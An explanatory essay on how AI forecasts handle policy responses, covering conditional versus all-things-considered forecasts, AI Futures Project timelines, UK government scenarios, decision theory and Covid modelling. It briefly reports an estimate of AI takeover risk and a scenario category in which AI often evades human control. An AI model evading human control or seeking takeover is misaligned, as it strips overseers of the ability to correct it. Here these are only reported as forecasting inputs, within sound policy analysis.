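# How AI Forecasts Treat Governance: No Response, Ideal Response or an Uncertain Variable

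## What does it mean to treat governance as a variable in a forecast?

AI forecasters try to estimate when artificial intelligence will reach given levels of ability and what will happen to the world when it does. They usually start from technical trends, such as the computing power used to train a system or the length of task it can finish alone. But AI development also depends on what institutions do. A government can buy AI systems, and it can license or subsidise the largest training runs. A court can make a developer pay for damage, a company can delay releasing a finished model for six months, and two rival states can sign a treaty or start an AI race. An institutional response is anything that governments, companies, courts or international bodies do because of AI developments, whether it helps or harms.

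Forecasters treat governance as a variable when they consider several forms the response could take, estimate how likely each is, and adjust the forecast accordingly. Many make the simpler choice of holding the response fixed. That is legitimate if the reader knows what they have fixed and at what value, but often the reader has to guess.

### Forecasts, scenarios and plans

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a probability attached. A scenario is a detailed, internally consistent story of one possible future, not necessarily the most likely one. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five scenarios, from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at nearly every cognitive task. It describes them as tools for testing policy rather than predictions, and gives no likelihoods. The Centre for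 Future Generations, a European think tank with its own AI scenarios, considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is both a scenario and a forecast. It tells a month-by-month story of AI automating its own research, with the stated goal of predictive accuracy. Daniel Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a legal and security publication, that at each point the team wrote down its best guess at the most likely continuation. A story built this way can still be unlikely as a whole. Ten steps in a row, each with a 70% chance given the ones before, have a joint chance of under 3%. The year in the title was the team's single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a very wide range of the tasks a person can. The team's medians, the dates by which they gave even odds of its arrival, were later.

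A year-by-year scenario can also be used to recommend policy. *AI 2040*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, describes what the group thinks governments should do, without claiming that they will. A reader who skips the preface could easily mistake it for a forecast like *AI 2027*.

A conditional forecast estimates what will happen if a stated condition holds. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters all thought an AI able to take over AI research would more likely than not arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, quotes the condition along with the date and adds that the dates move later if laboratories or governments act together to pace or pause the work. If they do, the forecast's condition will not have been met, so the outcome won't show whether the forecast was right.

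An all-things-considered forecast estimates what will actually happen, taking into account how likely each policy response is. Forecasters also use the phrase more narrowly. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project gives "all-things-considered" dates that correct its model for possible errors and shortages of training data, but those dates are still conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible.

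In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue to readers in government that conditional forecasts are useful for making decisions. An official who learns only that an event has a 20% chance does not know whether any particular decision would change that probability. They want forecasters to ask how the trajectory changes under different investments or different diplomacy.

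### Three treatments of the response

A forecaster can assume no response, meaning that no new policy changes the course of events. The result can serve as a baseline for measuring a policy's effect. Under an ideal-governance assumption, at least one decisive institution chooses well and carries out its choices competently. *AI 2040* is an example. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend". The remaining option is to treat the response as uncertain, list the forms it might take, and weigh them.

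Only a forecast that treats governance as an uncertain variable can be an all-things-considered forecast. Forecasts that assume no response or an ideal response answer useful "what if" questions, but they can mislead readers when someone quotes them without stating the assumption.

### Four meanings of "no response"

"No response" sounds like a single assumption, but forecasters use it for at least four.

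Treating governance as a variable can mean assuming that existing law stays as it is, so authorities keep enforcing the statutes and export controls already in force and nobody adds to them. Sarma and colleagues make a similar but looser assumption. They largely assume that current trends in investment and improvement will persist, but say that regulatory intervention, a technical plateau or a credit squeeze could break the trend.

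A weaker version of the condition excludes only a deliberate slowdown, meaning a decision by companies or governments to develop AI more slowly than is technically feasible. Governments could still invest heavily in data centres, tax AI profits or require the leading laboratories to do military work. The AI Futures Project did not explicitly adopt this meaning until August 2026. Before then, its supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, while some of the forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. Readers therefore could not tell which assumption the forecasts reflected.

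The Government Office for Science uses "no response" in a different sense. Its scenarios leave out any intervention by the UK government, so that British departments can test their own policies against each one, but other governments still act. In one scenario allied countries agree on shared safety standards, in another governments make growing use of trade controls, and in "Take-Off" the United States controls access to the leading systems while China follows close behind. The scenarios are therefore no-response forecasts for the UK but not for the United States, because they already include American policy.

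Finally, "no response" could mean that nobody reacts at all, including regulators, companies, customers and courts. A bare extrapolation comes close to assuming this, though hardly anyone asserts it. One simple model from the AI Futures Project tracks how much AI speeds up programmers. On Kokotajlo's median estimates, programmers now work at twice the speed they would without AI, the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and the leading company could do without human programmers at twenty times normal speed. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. The calculation doesn't account for anyone objecting during that time. But the five-month figure comes from a world in which investors and companies were reacting to AI by spending enormous sums on it, so the extrapolation includes the effects of those earlier reactions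 while leaving out any new ones.

### A response has more than one dimension

Governance responses vary separately in timing, strength, competence and who makes them, so they don't fit on a single scale from little to much. For example, a strict licensing law can arrive two years after the systems it was meant to cover, and a careful, competent rule may have little relevance if it applies in a country with no leading AI company.

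Scenario writers have to simplify all this. The Centre for Future Generations reduced its main drivers to nine yes-or-no questions, which allow 512 combinations before any are ruled out. Two concern governments directly. One is whether a group of at least 20 countries, including the United States, the EU and China, has adopted a binding agreement restricting the most powerful AI development. The other is whether the American and Chinese governments have both launched huge projects to reach a decisive advantage before the other. The definitions are concrete, but a "yes" covers both an agreement that inspectors enforce and one that its members ignore. The Government Office for Science instead scores global cooperation from one to five, which captures degrees of cooperation but little about governments' competence.

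More government action can also increase the danger. The Centre included the question about rival projects partly because an arms race could lead developers to cut corners on safety. In "Take-Off", competition between the United States and China makes safety a lower priority and speeds up the deployment of AI. So a forecaster who leaves out institutional response has not necessarily described the worst case.

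### Putting the pieces together

The standard way to combine several possible responses is a weighted sum:

P(outcome) = sum over responses g of P(g) × P(outcome | g)

Here g is one possible response, P(g) is its probability, and P(outcome | g) is the probability of the outcome given that response. The responses must cover every possibility without overlapping.

Suppose we want to forecast whether a major AI disaster will happen within ten years, and institutions could do nothing, respond clumsily or respond competently. All the figures in this example are invented.

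| Response | Chance of this response | Chance of disaster given it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 40% | 12 points |
| Clumsy | 50% | 30% | 15 points |
| Competent | 20% | 5% | 1 point |
| Total | 100% | | 28% |

The all-things-considered forecast is 28%. It would be 40% with all the weight on "none" and 5% with all the weight on "competent". Three forecasters could agree on every technical fact and every figure in the third column and still publish forecasts that differ by up to a factor of eight.

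The estimated effect of competent policy also depends on the baseline. It is 35 percentage points compared with no response, but seems to be only 23 compared with the 28% figure, because that figure already includes a one-in-five chance of competent policy.

Now suppose the clumsy response is a botched race that raises the chance of disaster to 60%. The overall chance of disaster rises to 43%, which is higher than the figure for doing nothing. Whether a no-response forecast overstates the danger therefore depends on what the likely responses would do, not just on whether governments usually act eventually.

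So far we have treated how likely each response is and how dangerous the world is given that response as separate questions. In practice, both depend on how fast AI advances. Rapid progress leaves legislators less time and is more dangerous in itself. We can add this to the example by assuming that fast and slow progress are equally likely and splitting the invented figures between them.

| Response | Chance if AI is fast | Chance if AI is slow | Disaster if fast | Disaster if slow |
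|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% | 65% | 15% |
| Clumsy | 45% | 55% | 50% | 10% |
| Competent | 5% | 35% | 8% | 2% |

Averaging each pair of columns gives exactly the figures in the first table. Yet the chance of disaster is now about 55% in the fast world and 8% in the slow one, or roughly 32% overall, compared with 28% from the separate estimates. The formula still holds, but estimating its two inputs separately understates the risk, because good responses are concentrated in the slow world, where they are needed least. If rapid progress instead frightened governments into responding well, separate estimates would overstate the risk.

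The overall chance of disaster changes by only four points, but the conditional chances change much more. Five out of six of the invented futures in which nobody responds are fast, so the chance of disaster in them is about 57%, well above 40%. In the futures with a competent response, it is under 3%. Comparing those two groups would lead someone to attribute a reduction of some 54 points to policy, but switching from no response to a competent one without changing the speed lowers the chance by only 35 points, and the rest of the gap comes from speed.

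The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar distinction about climate change. Human action lowered the risk by cutting emissions below the business-as-usual level. Evidence that temperatures are less sensitive to emissions than people feared lowered only the estimate of the risk, which had been smaller all along. Similarly, a lack of response can both cause harm and be evidence that events moved too quickly for anyone to respond.

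### Policy from outside the model and from inside it

The simple assumptions make policy exogenous, which means the modeller sets it from outside the model. An exogenous policy can be generous, harsh or absent, but it does not react to events in the model, just as a heating timer comes on at six in the morning in both January and July. The model itself produces endogenous policy in response to those events, as a thermostat switches on the heating when the room gets cold.

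The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios fall somewhere in between. The team excluded every combination with a US–China arms race but no AI able to speed up AI research at least threefold, because it judged that governments were unlikely to treat AI as a top security priority without such gains. It also assumes that a public backlash makes an international agreement more likely, and in its "Diplomacy" scenarios a major AI incident sharply slows the growth of training runs. Policy responds to events in these scenarios, but the team chose both the events and the responses. A fully endogenous model would need a rule for how institutions behave, and its builders would have to accept whatever policies the rule produced.

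Institutions can respond to a forecast itself. Sarma and colleagues warn that predictions about AI may provoke regulation that alters AI's course in unintended ways. If so, publishing a forecast that assumes institutions won't respond changes the probability that they will. Forecasts can also help bring about what they describe. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The semiconductor industry adopted it as a planning baseline, and firms that expected their rivals to keep pace with it worked to do the same.

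## Why do many AI forecasts assume no new policy?

Forecasters usually leave out new policy for reasons other than expecting governments to do nothing. Some want to estimate first how soon AI could reach a given level if nobody held it back. Others write for officials and leave policy out so that the officials can add their own. These are good reasons, but they justify leaving out different things, and other people often omit them when quoting the result.

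### Dates that assume no slowdown

The AI Futures Project published dates for more than a year before its forecasters agreed on what the dates assumed. Their milestones include the Automated Coder, an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their documentation implied an allowance for slowdowns, which did not match what some of them had assumed, and that they had not thought much about the question.

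The timelines forecast behind *AI 2027* included a subjective adjustment for geopolitics and the wider economy, so a careful reader could reasonably assume that its dates already allowed for a modest chance of a war over Taiwan or a strict licensing law. If one forecaster had made that allowance and a colleague had not, part of the gap between their dates reflected a disagreement about politics, and nobody outside the group could tell how much.

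The forecasters now all assume the fastest technically feasible pace. They say this makes a forecast more informative than trying to account for the likelihood of various levels of slowdown. Suppose someone publishes a 45% chance that a milestone will arrive next year. They might think the technology has a 90% chance of being ready and governments have a 50% chance of stopping it in time. Or they might give the technology only a 50% chance and governments a 10% chance of stopping it. Anyone deciding whether to campaign for a slowdown would want to know whether the danger without one is 90% or 50%, and they can't tell from the 45% figure. Also, people who are good at estimating how much AI speeds up programmers have no obvious advantage in predicting what Congress will do.

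These are the August dates for the Automated Coder, all under the new condition.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's last date, October 2070, leaves a one-in-ten chance that the Automated Coder will still not exist by then, even if nobody deliberately slows the work down. The long tail therefore reflects technical doubts, though before August a reader might have taken it for a guess about treaties.

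The dates moved sharply in November. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that roughly 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, gives METR's central figure as 1.9 times the earlier rate. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which fits *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), where Lifland, Halstead and colleagues use METR's report to derive a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. In even their most aggressive August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

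The next milestone after the Automated Coder is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which arrives roughly when a company would rather have automated researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without any AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given it even odds of arriving before 2029. All the forecasters now expect it in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

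Lifland and colleagues reached these figures in several ways. A straight-line extrapolation of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing which ideas to pursue, gives July or September 2027. Extending the trend in how much AI developers' staff say AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The group also ran its main model and kept only the runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, which gave a median of February 2027. None of these calculations includes the possibility that a regulator, a treaty or a company board might block further development. The group's model can estimate the effect of policies that cut the computing power available for AI development, but only if a user enters the cut. The condition therefore describes how the group calculated its dates, and leaving it out changes the forecast.

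The November wording is also easier to apply than the August one. Taken literally, "as fast as is technically feasible" might exclude tight budgets or a two-year wait for a grid connection, which companies have faced throughout the period the forecasters extrapolate from. "No substantial deliberate slowdown" allows these ordinary constraints and excludes only a large delay that somebody chooses.

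The same post calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which helps explain why its date assumes no slowdown. If the date were pushed back to account for the chance that people heed the warning, a warning expected to persuade more people would have to give a later date, and so would be weaker. A date that assumes no slowdown is also more alarming, which doesn't make it wrong but is a reason to keep the assumption in mind.

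Disagreements between forecasts should also be easier to understand if every forecast uses the same policy assumption. thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 "if we do nothing to slow down". Only the 2028 estimate states that condition. It probably applies to both, but readers have to decide that for themselves.

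### A condition written into the question

The organisers of a large survey have to write their assumptions into the question, and respondents may interpret them differently. Katja Grace and colleagues ran the best-known surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. They asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning unaided machines that can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that human scientific activity would continue without major negative disruption. They also had to consider whether the machines were feasible, not whether anyone would adopt them, so a law against robot surgeons should not affect their answers.

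*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers to the 2023 survey. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The abstract gives this date together with the survey's condition that science continues without major disruption.

A nuclear war would surely count as a major negative disruption to science, but a ten-year international ban on large training runs is harder to classify. Chemists and biologists would keep working, while the work that matters most to the question would stop. One researcher might exclude such a ban as a disruption, while another might treat it as ordinary politics and give a later date. The condition is easier to apply to catastrophes than to laws, and the combined date may blend the two readings in unknown proportions.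 The AI Futures Project had the same problem with three forecasters rather than thousands.

Respondents who allowed for a ban probably distorted the 2047 figure only modestly, since other features of the question's wording matter far more. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines could carry out every occupation, instead of every task, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. That change in phrasing moved the date by almost seventy years, far more than respondents in 2023 are likely to have allowed for a ban.

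In the surveys' questions about danger, by contrast, respondents assume only that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, and then judge how good or bad it will be for humanity. They aren't told to ignore regulation, so an optimist may be counting on a competent government. Combining the surveys' dates with their danger estimates therefore mixes forecasts that set some disruptions aside with forecasts in which respondents could assume any policy response.

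### Leaving room for the reader's own policy

The UK Government Office for Science left British policy out of its AI scenarios for 2030 for a different reason, which was to let departments test their own policies against them. It developed a first set in 2023, published it in April 2025 and replaced it in June 2026. A scenario that already included a policy would be a poor test of it. If one of the five scenarios included a British licensing law for advanced AI, an official considering such a law would find its benefits already counted, and could easily conclude that licensing adds nothing. An official considering the opposite policy would first have to work out what that future would look like without the law.

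For the 2023 set, the Office combined workshops involving more than 70 experts with General Morphological Analysis, which lists the possible combinations of several variables and removes those that make no sense. The team chose five factors that were highly important and highly uncertain, and described two plausible extremes for each. This gave 32 combinations, and checking every outcome against every other reduced them to 13. The experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, and the team wrote a full narrative for each.

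The 2026 set keeps this framework but has six uncertainties, because the Office separated job loss from the spread of AI use after feedback from reviewers. It scores each uncertainty from 1 to 5.

| Uncertainty | What a score of 1 means in 2030 | What a score of 5 means in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI automates many digital tasks but struggles with long, open-ended ones | AI outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities |
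| Distribution and model access | A few companies and countries monopolise the leading systems | Many compete, and everyone can afford access |
| Security | AI often evades human control, and misuse is severe | AI acts as intended, and misuse is less frequent and severe |
| Adoption | Use is regular but limited to certain tasks and sectors | AI is part of daily life and has great autonomy |
| Labour displacement | AI mainly assists workers and creates many new roles | AI mainly replaces workers |
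| Global cooperation | Rivalry leads to fragmentation and conflict | Rivalry persists, but nations agree on shared standards |

The scores are relative to what the Office considers plausible by 2030. A capability score of 1 still means AI that is substantially better than in 2026, and a security score of 5 still includes some malicious use.

Global cooperation is a matter of policy too, but the scenarios vary it while holding British policy fixed, most likely because British ministers do not control it. They can choose a British licensing regime, but not whether the US and China agree on standards, so they need a policy that works either way. The Office expects countries behind the leaders to depend on access to technology and on partnerships. A plan that relies on shared international safety standards might do well in "Augmented Growth", where allies agree on them, and badly in "Take-Off",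 where an arms race has pushed safety aside. Departments could not have learned this from the scenarios if the Office had fixed cooperation at its present level.

Leaving out new British policy makes some of the scenarios strange. In "Slow Burn", considerable public opposition to AI and populist parties' campaigns against its use deter some organisations from adopting it. But the scenario cannot show the British government responding with a new law, because the rules of the exercise exclude it. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that public trust could prove one of the most important factors in adoption, particularly if it results in significant government intervention, and that such intervention is out of scope.

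This gap matters less to a department testing its own bill, which can add the bill to the scenarios, than to one planning around somebody else's decisions. For example, a health official who wants to know how many hospitals will use AI in 2030 needs some view of what Parliament will permit, and the five scenarios deliberately leave that out.

### Can a government predict its own decision?

Some philosophers would defend, on principle, leaving the probability of new policy out of a forecast. Isaac Levi held that "deliberation crowds out prediction", meaning that someone deciding between options cannot coherently assign probabilities to which one they will choose. Wolfgang Spohn argued in the 1970s that a model of a decision should contain no probabilities for the decision-maker's own acts. If they are right, a minister who is still deciding whether to introduce a licensing law should not assign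 a 30% probability to introducing it.

The simplest consideration in their favour is that such a probability does no work. In a standard account of rational choice, the value of an option is

EU(a) = sum over states s of P(s | a) × U(a, s)

Here a is the option, s is a way the world might turn out, P(s | a) is the probability of s if the person chooses a, and U(a, s) is how good the result would be. The person calculates this value for each option and chooses the option with the highest. The formula does not use P(a), the probability of choosing a. In the invented disaster example from the previous section, an official who could choose the response would compare a 40% chance of disaster after doing nothing with 30% after a clumsy policy and 5% after a competent one. The overall figure of 28% would not help, because it averages over the responses the official is choosing between.

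That shows only that the probability is unnecessary. Levi and Spohn make the stronger claim that it is incoherent, and one of their arguments concerns betting. Philosophers often explain a person's degree of belief by the price that person would pay for a bet. Suppose the minister can buy a ticket that pays £100 if the licensing law goes ahead. If the minister has no strong preference about the law, buying the ticket at any price below £100 is worthwhile, because the minister can then make the law go ahead and collect the £100. The price the minister would pay therefore doesn't measure how likely the minister thought the law was.

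Levi has another argument. An option must be something the person regards as a serious possibility. Suppose the minister is certain of choosing rationally and can see that one of the two courses is worse. The minister must then be certain of not choosing it, so it isn't a serious possibility and was never an option. Advice to choose the better option is then empty, because there is no other option to compare it with. Levi avoids this conclusion by denying that people assign probabilities to their options while they deliberate.

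Alan Hájek replied to these arguments in "Deliberation Welcomes Prediction" (2016). He rejects the idea that a degree of belief is just a betting price. Offering the minister a bet changes the minister's incentives, so it is a poor way to measure what the minister believed beforehand, but that doesn't show the minister had no belief to measure. Levi's argument about options depends on the minister being certain of acting rationally, and few people are entitled to that certainty. A minister who knows that tiredness or party pressure sometimes leads to bad decisions can give the worse course a small probability, and it remains a genuine option. People do seem to think about themselves this way. Someone can be undecided about going to the gym this evening and still know from experience that they probably won't.

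Hájek's position seems stronger. Levi's case requires an unusually confident decision-maker, and the betting argument only proves something about bets. But even if Hájek is right that a minister may predict the decision, the minister doesn't need that prediction to use the formula. The Office therefore has a practical reason to leave British policy out, whether Hájek or Levi is right.

The dispute also concerns only the choices of the person deliberating. Levi and Spohn have no objection to a British minister putting a 20% probability on an American licensing law, since the minister is not deciding whether America will have one. For the same reason, their argument gives the AI Futures Project no grounds for declining to estimate how likely governments are to slow AI down. Its forecasters would like governments to do so, but they don't make that decision. They give no estimate because they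 think a conditional forecast is more useful, and critics can judge that choice on its usefulness.

The argument applies less widely than it seems to, even within a government. The UK government is made up of many people, and an official in one department can sensibly predict what another will do. Britain must also hold a general election by August 2029, so the ministers of 2026 may not be in office in 2030 and cannot decide now whether their successors will keep a law. A legislator has only one vote and can forecast how other members will vote. Britain also has some influence over global cooperation, because it takes part in the negotiations. Treating British policy as chosen and everything foreign as given is a convenient simplification for the Office's readers, but it will mislead diplomats more than hospital planners.

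### What happens to the condition when people quote the date

The November 2026 update came only three months after its authors had settled on their condition. Its summary includes the condition in brackets after the forecast for 2027, but its subtitle, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", does not. (An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves AI research, which produces better AI, and so on at increasing speed.) Kokotajlo shared the forecast on X in nearly the same words, also without the condition.

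Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) opens its list of alarming quotations with Kokotajlo's statement that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". The article never mentions that the forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown. It quotes him accurately and gives several reasons for doubt, including that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in the METR report and that the influx of money and computing power may not continue. It also discusses state laws and negotiations in Congress over independent audits of AI companies, but it treats them as a separate subject, so a reader would not learn that the date depends on what such institutions do.

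Other coverage varied in how it presented the forecast's condition. 凤凰网 said in its headline that a superhuman AI researcher might arrive next year, and gave the condition in the body of the article. Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, appeared in the defence publication Defense One under a headline in which experts say superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". The "may" helps, but it could refer to any kind of uncertainty, and many people read only the headline. thezvi quoted Kokotajlo's version without the condition and the full version with it, a few lines apart.

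Leaving out the missing clause can make an unlikely outcome sound likely. Suppose, again with invented figures, that "likely" means a 55% chance if there is no slowdown, and that there is a one-in-five chance of a slowdown big enough to push the milestone out of 2027. The chance that the milestone arrives in 2027 is then 80% of 55%, or 44%. A newspaper should therefore report it as "more likely not" rather than "likely", even though nobody has changed their mind about the technology. Omitting the condition also makes the outcome sound inevitable, when the forecast was published to persuade people to prevent it.

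Before August 2026, journalists could not have stated the condition, because the AI Futures Project had not yet said whether its new date for superintelligence accounted for possible government action. In January, The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported that the group had moved that date back to 2034, and described this as a delay to a "doom timeline". A reader might reasonably have wondered whether governments had helped cause the delay. Kokotajlo's explanation was that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario.

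The AI Futures Project already knew that readers easily overlook qualifications. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* "to prevent misunderstandings", because readers had been mistaking the most likely year for a confident prediction. Two months later the group published a post on how its forecasts had changed, subtitled "Correcting common misunderstandings". Both corrections dealt with the dates, which are easier to explain than a condition attached to them.

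The assumption of no new policy matters most to legislators, because they could make it false. On 30 September 2026 Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee about AI companies' plans to automate their own research. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) gives the estimate for when they would succeed as "about 50% chance by end of 2028". That sentence states no condition, so a senator who took it as a prediction of what will happen might think it already accounted for the chance of new legislation. Under the rule the group had adopted six weeks earlier, the figure would be the chance if Congress and everyone else did nothing to slow the companies down, which is much closer to what a legislator needs to know.

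Forecasters can make an assumption of no new policy harder to overlook by also giving an estimate that allows for policy responses. Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board who used to lead safety work at the US government's main AI agency, gave both estimates in a series of lectures in November. According to the introduction to Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he puts the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and thinks it remains exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. The second estimate is vague, but it shows readers that the coin flip is not his forecast of what will happen.

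## Do forecasts without a response overstate the danger?

If Christiano is right, a forecast that leaves out the policy response exaggerates the danger only a little. But there is a general argument that such forecasts exaggerate it a lot, because people who predict disasters forget how hard others will work to prevent them.

### Sleepwalk bias

The philosopher Stefan Schubert named this tendency "sleepwalk bias" in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016). His examples include Marx, who expected the ruling classes to do too little to avert a revolution, and later forecasts that the world would run short of resources. Another is the millennium bug, a fault in software that stored years as two digits and so could mistake 2000 for 1900. Schubert says most of these cases could have ended in catastrophe if people had not worked to prevent it.

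Schubert suggests two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it. People also confuse predictions with warnings. A prediction is an all-things-considered forecast that the speaker would bet on, while a warning is a conditional forecast of what will happen if nobody acts. Many failed predictions of doom look better if we read them as warnings. One of his readers defended Malthus this way, since Malthus said only that food would run out if population grew without limit.

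Speakers have a reason to blur the difference between a conditional forecast and an unqualified one. "If nobody acts, there will be a disaster" is not very frightening, because people expect somebody to act. "There will be a disaster" is more alarming and so more likely to prompt action, but if people do act, the prediction will probably turn out false.

Other readers offered counterexamples. In 1914 diplomats had more than a month to stop a European war and failed. Before the 2008 financial crisis, traders took reckless risks on the assumption that the authorities had recessions under control. Schubert replied that he had claimed only that people act in time more often than others expect, not that they always do. If people expect inaction in eight out of ten looming disasters and it happens in five, they are biased, even though half the disasters still occur. A true counterexample needs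 someone who wrongly predicted that institutions would act, as the traders of 2008 arguably did.

Schubert also limited what follows from the argument. It is one reason to worry somewhat less about existential risk, and stronger reasons could outweigh it. People who study such risks for a living may already have corrected for the bias, or overcorrected. He later listed conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

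- The disaster arrives too fast.
- It is hard to observe or uncertain.
- Voters care more about something else.
- The parties are in conflict, or each hopes the others will pay.
- The problem is technically harder than it looked.

Schubert guessed that people don't distinguish enough between cases that meet these five conditions and cases that don't. If he is right, forecasters shouldn't lower every estimate of doom by the same amount. Advanced AI could meet all five, and Schubert named it as a possible example of a danger that is hard to observe.

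### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A self-defeating forecast makes the predicted event less likely, so publishing it changes the right answer. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a post that builds on Schubert's, recommends conditional forecasts instead, one that assumes no response and one that assumes a strong response. These don't become wrong just because people react to them.

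An unconditional forecast is usually still possible, as a reader of that post pointed out. Suppose the true chance of a disaster depends on the published one, with these invented numbers:

true chance = 60% − ½ × published chance

Suppose people respond to a published forecast of danger by reducing the risk, so that the true chance is 60% minus half the published figure. Publishing 60% would lower the chance to 30%, while publishing 30% would lower it only to 45%. A forecast of 40% would be correct, because 60 minus half of 40 is 40. At least one such consistent forecast always exists if the true chance changes without jumps as the published one changes.

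If a government's reaction is all-or-nothing, there may be no forecast that stays accurate once published. For example, a government might ban a technology whenever the published chance of harm exceeds 50%, which cuts the true chance to 10%, and otherwise do nothing, which leaves it at 60%. Any published figure up to 50% is then too low, and any figure above it is too high. In practice, forecasters rarely know the government's exact threshold. With that uncertainty, the chance they expect changes gradually as the published figure rises, so they can usually find a figure that matches it.

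Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. Sarma and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, use "reflexivity" to mean the influence of forecasts on the events they describe. Forecasts of rapid AI progress attract money and talent, which may speed up the work, while forecasts of slow progress may reduce investment or make people complacent. Shared dates can help safety researchers and regulators prepare together, much as Moore's Law helped chip makers coordinate. But forecasters and AI companies share friends and incentives, so they may make the same mistakes and reinforce them in each other.

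A forecast that dangerous AI will arrive in 2027 can therefore be self-fulfilling about the date, if it persuades investors to fund the technology, and self-defeating about the danger, if it persuades legislators to restrict it. Sleepwalk bias concerns only the second effect, so we can't use it to judge which will be larger.

### A forecast of Covid deaths with no response

The Covid pandemic is a rare chance to compare a no-response forecast with what happened. *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon et al., 2020), published on 16 March 2020, gave the results of a simulation by Imperial College London. In the simulation, people met at home, at school, at work and in the community, and early in the epidemic each infected person passed the virus to 2.4 others on average. Without control measures or changes in behaviour, 81% of the population would catch the virus and about 0.9% of those infected would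 die, or roughly half a million people in Great Britain.

The team also simulated several responses. These are its estimates of deaths in Great Britain, all at the same rate of spread.

| Response | Deaths |
|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 |
| Isolation of cases, household quarantine and distancing by over-70s, for a few months | About 250,000 |
| Isolation, quarantine and distancing by everyone, for up to two years | 85,000–98,000 |
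| The same, plus closing schools and universities | 8,700–39,000 |

In the last two rows, distancing and any school closures begin when weekly Covid cases in intensive care pass a threshold and stop when cases fall to a quarter of that threshold. Policy is therefore endogenous, like the thermostat's heating. The ranges come from using different thresholds, and acting later leads to more deaths.

The government issued advice on distancing and quarantine on the day the report appeared and ordered a lockdown a week later. By the end of 2023 the UK had recorded more than 235,000 deaths involving Covid, according to The Week's *UK’s COVID lockdown delay led to 23 000 excess deaths inquiry concludes* (2025). That is less than half the no-response figure but about six times the highest figure in the table's last row.

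These comparisons are rough because the 235,000 deaths include Northern Ireland and cover nearly four years, during which new variants spread and vaccines arrived. The early figures are easier to compare. *Comparing the impact on COVID‐19 mortality of self‐imposed behavior change* (Jamison, Bundy and colleagues, 2021) gives 33,998 UK deaths by 16 May 2020. In about two months, the country had almost reached the top of the Imperial team's range for two years of its strongest response. The no-response forecast was too pessimistic a guide to what would happen, and the strong-response forecast was too optimistic.

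Ferguson and colleagues did not show sleepwalk bias. They called a total absence of measures and behaviour change "unlikely", and wrote that people would very probably change their behaviour even without orders. Their figure of 510,000 deaths was a clearly labelled warning in Schubert's sense, but readers could still miss the label. *Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?* describes how the Daily Telegraph reported predictions of deaths on this scale the next day, after a "jaw-dropping press briefing". The warning may also have been partly self-defeating, since the team said its results had informed policy in the UK and elsewhere.

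### How much did people do without orders?

Much of the response to Covid-19 came from ordinary people, so a forecaster would need to predict their behaviour as well as the government's. Jamison and colleagues studied 13 Western European countries between March and May 2020, using phone location data to find when visits to workplaces, shops and stations fell below normal and stayed there. They counted the drop as voluntary until the government told people to stay at home, and looked at deaths about 18 days later to allow for the delay between infection and death.

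Voluntary changes in behaviour cut the daily growth rate of deaths by 9.2 percentage points, and government closures cut it by 14.0. The margins of error overlap, so the two effects may be closer than they look. "Voluntary" only means that no law required the changes. In Britain, movement fell on 12 March, eleven days before the lockdown, but people were also following official advice for the second half of that period.

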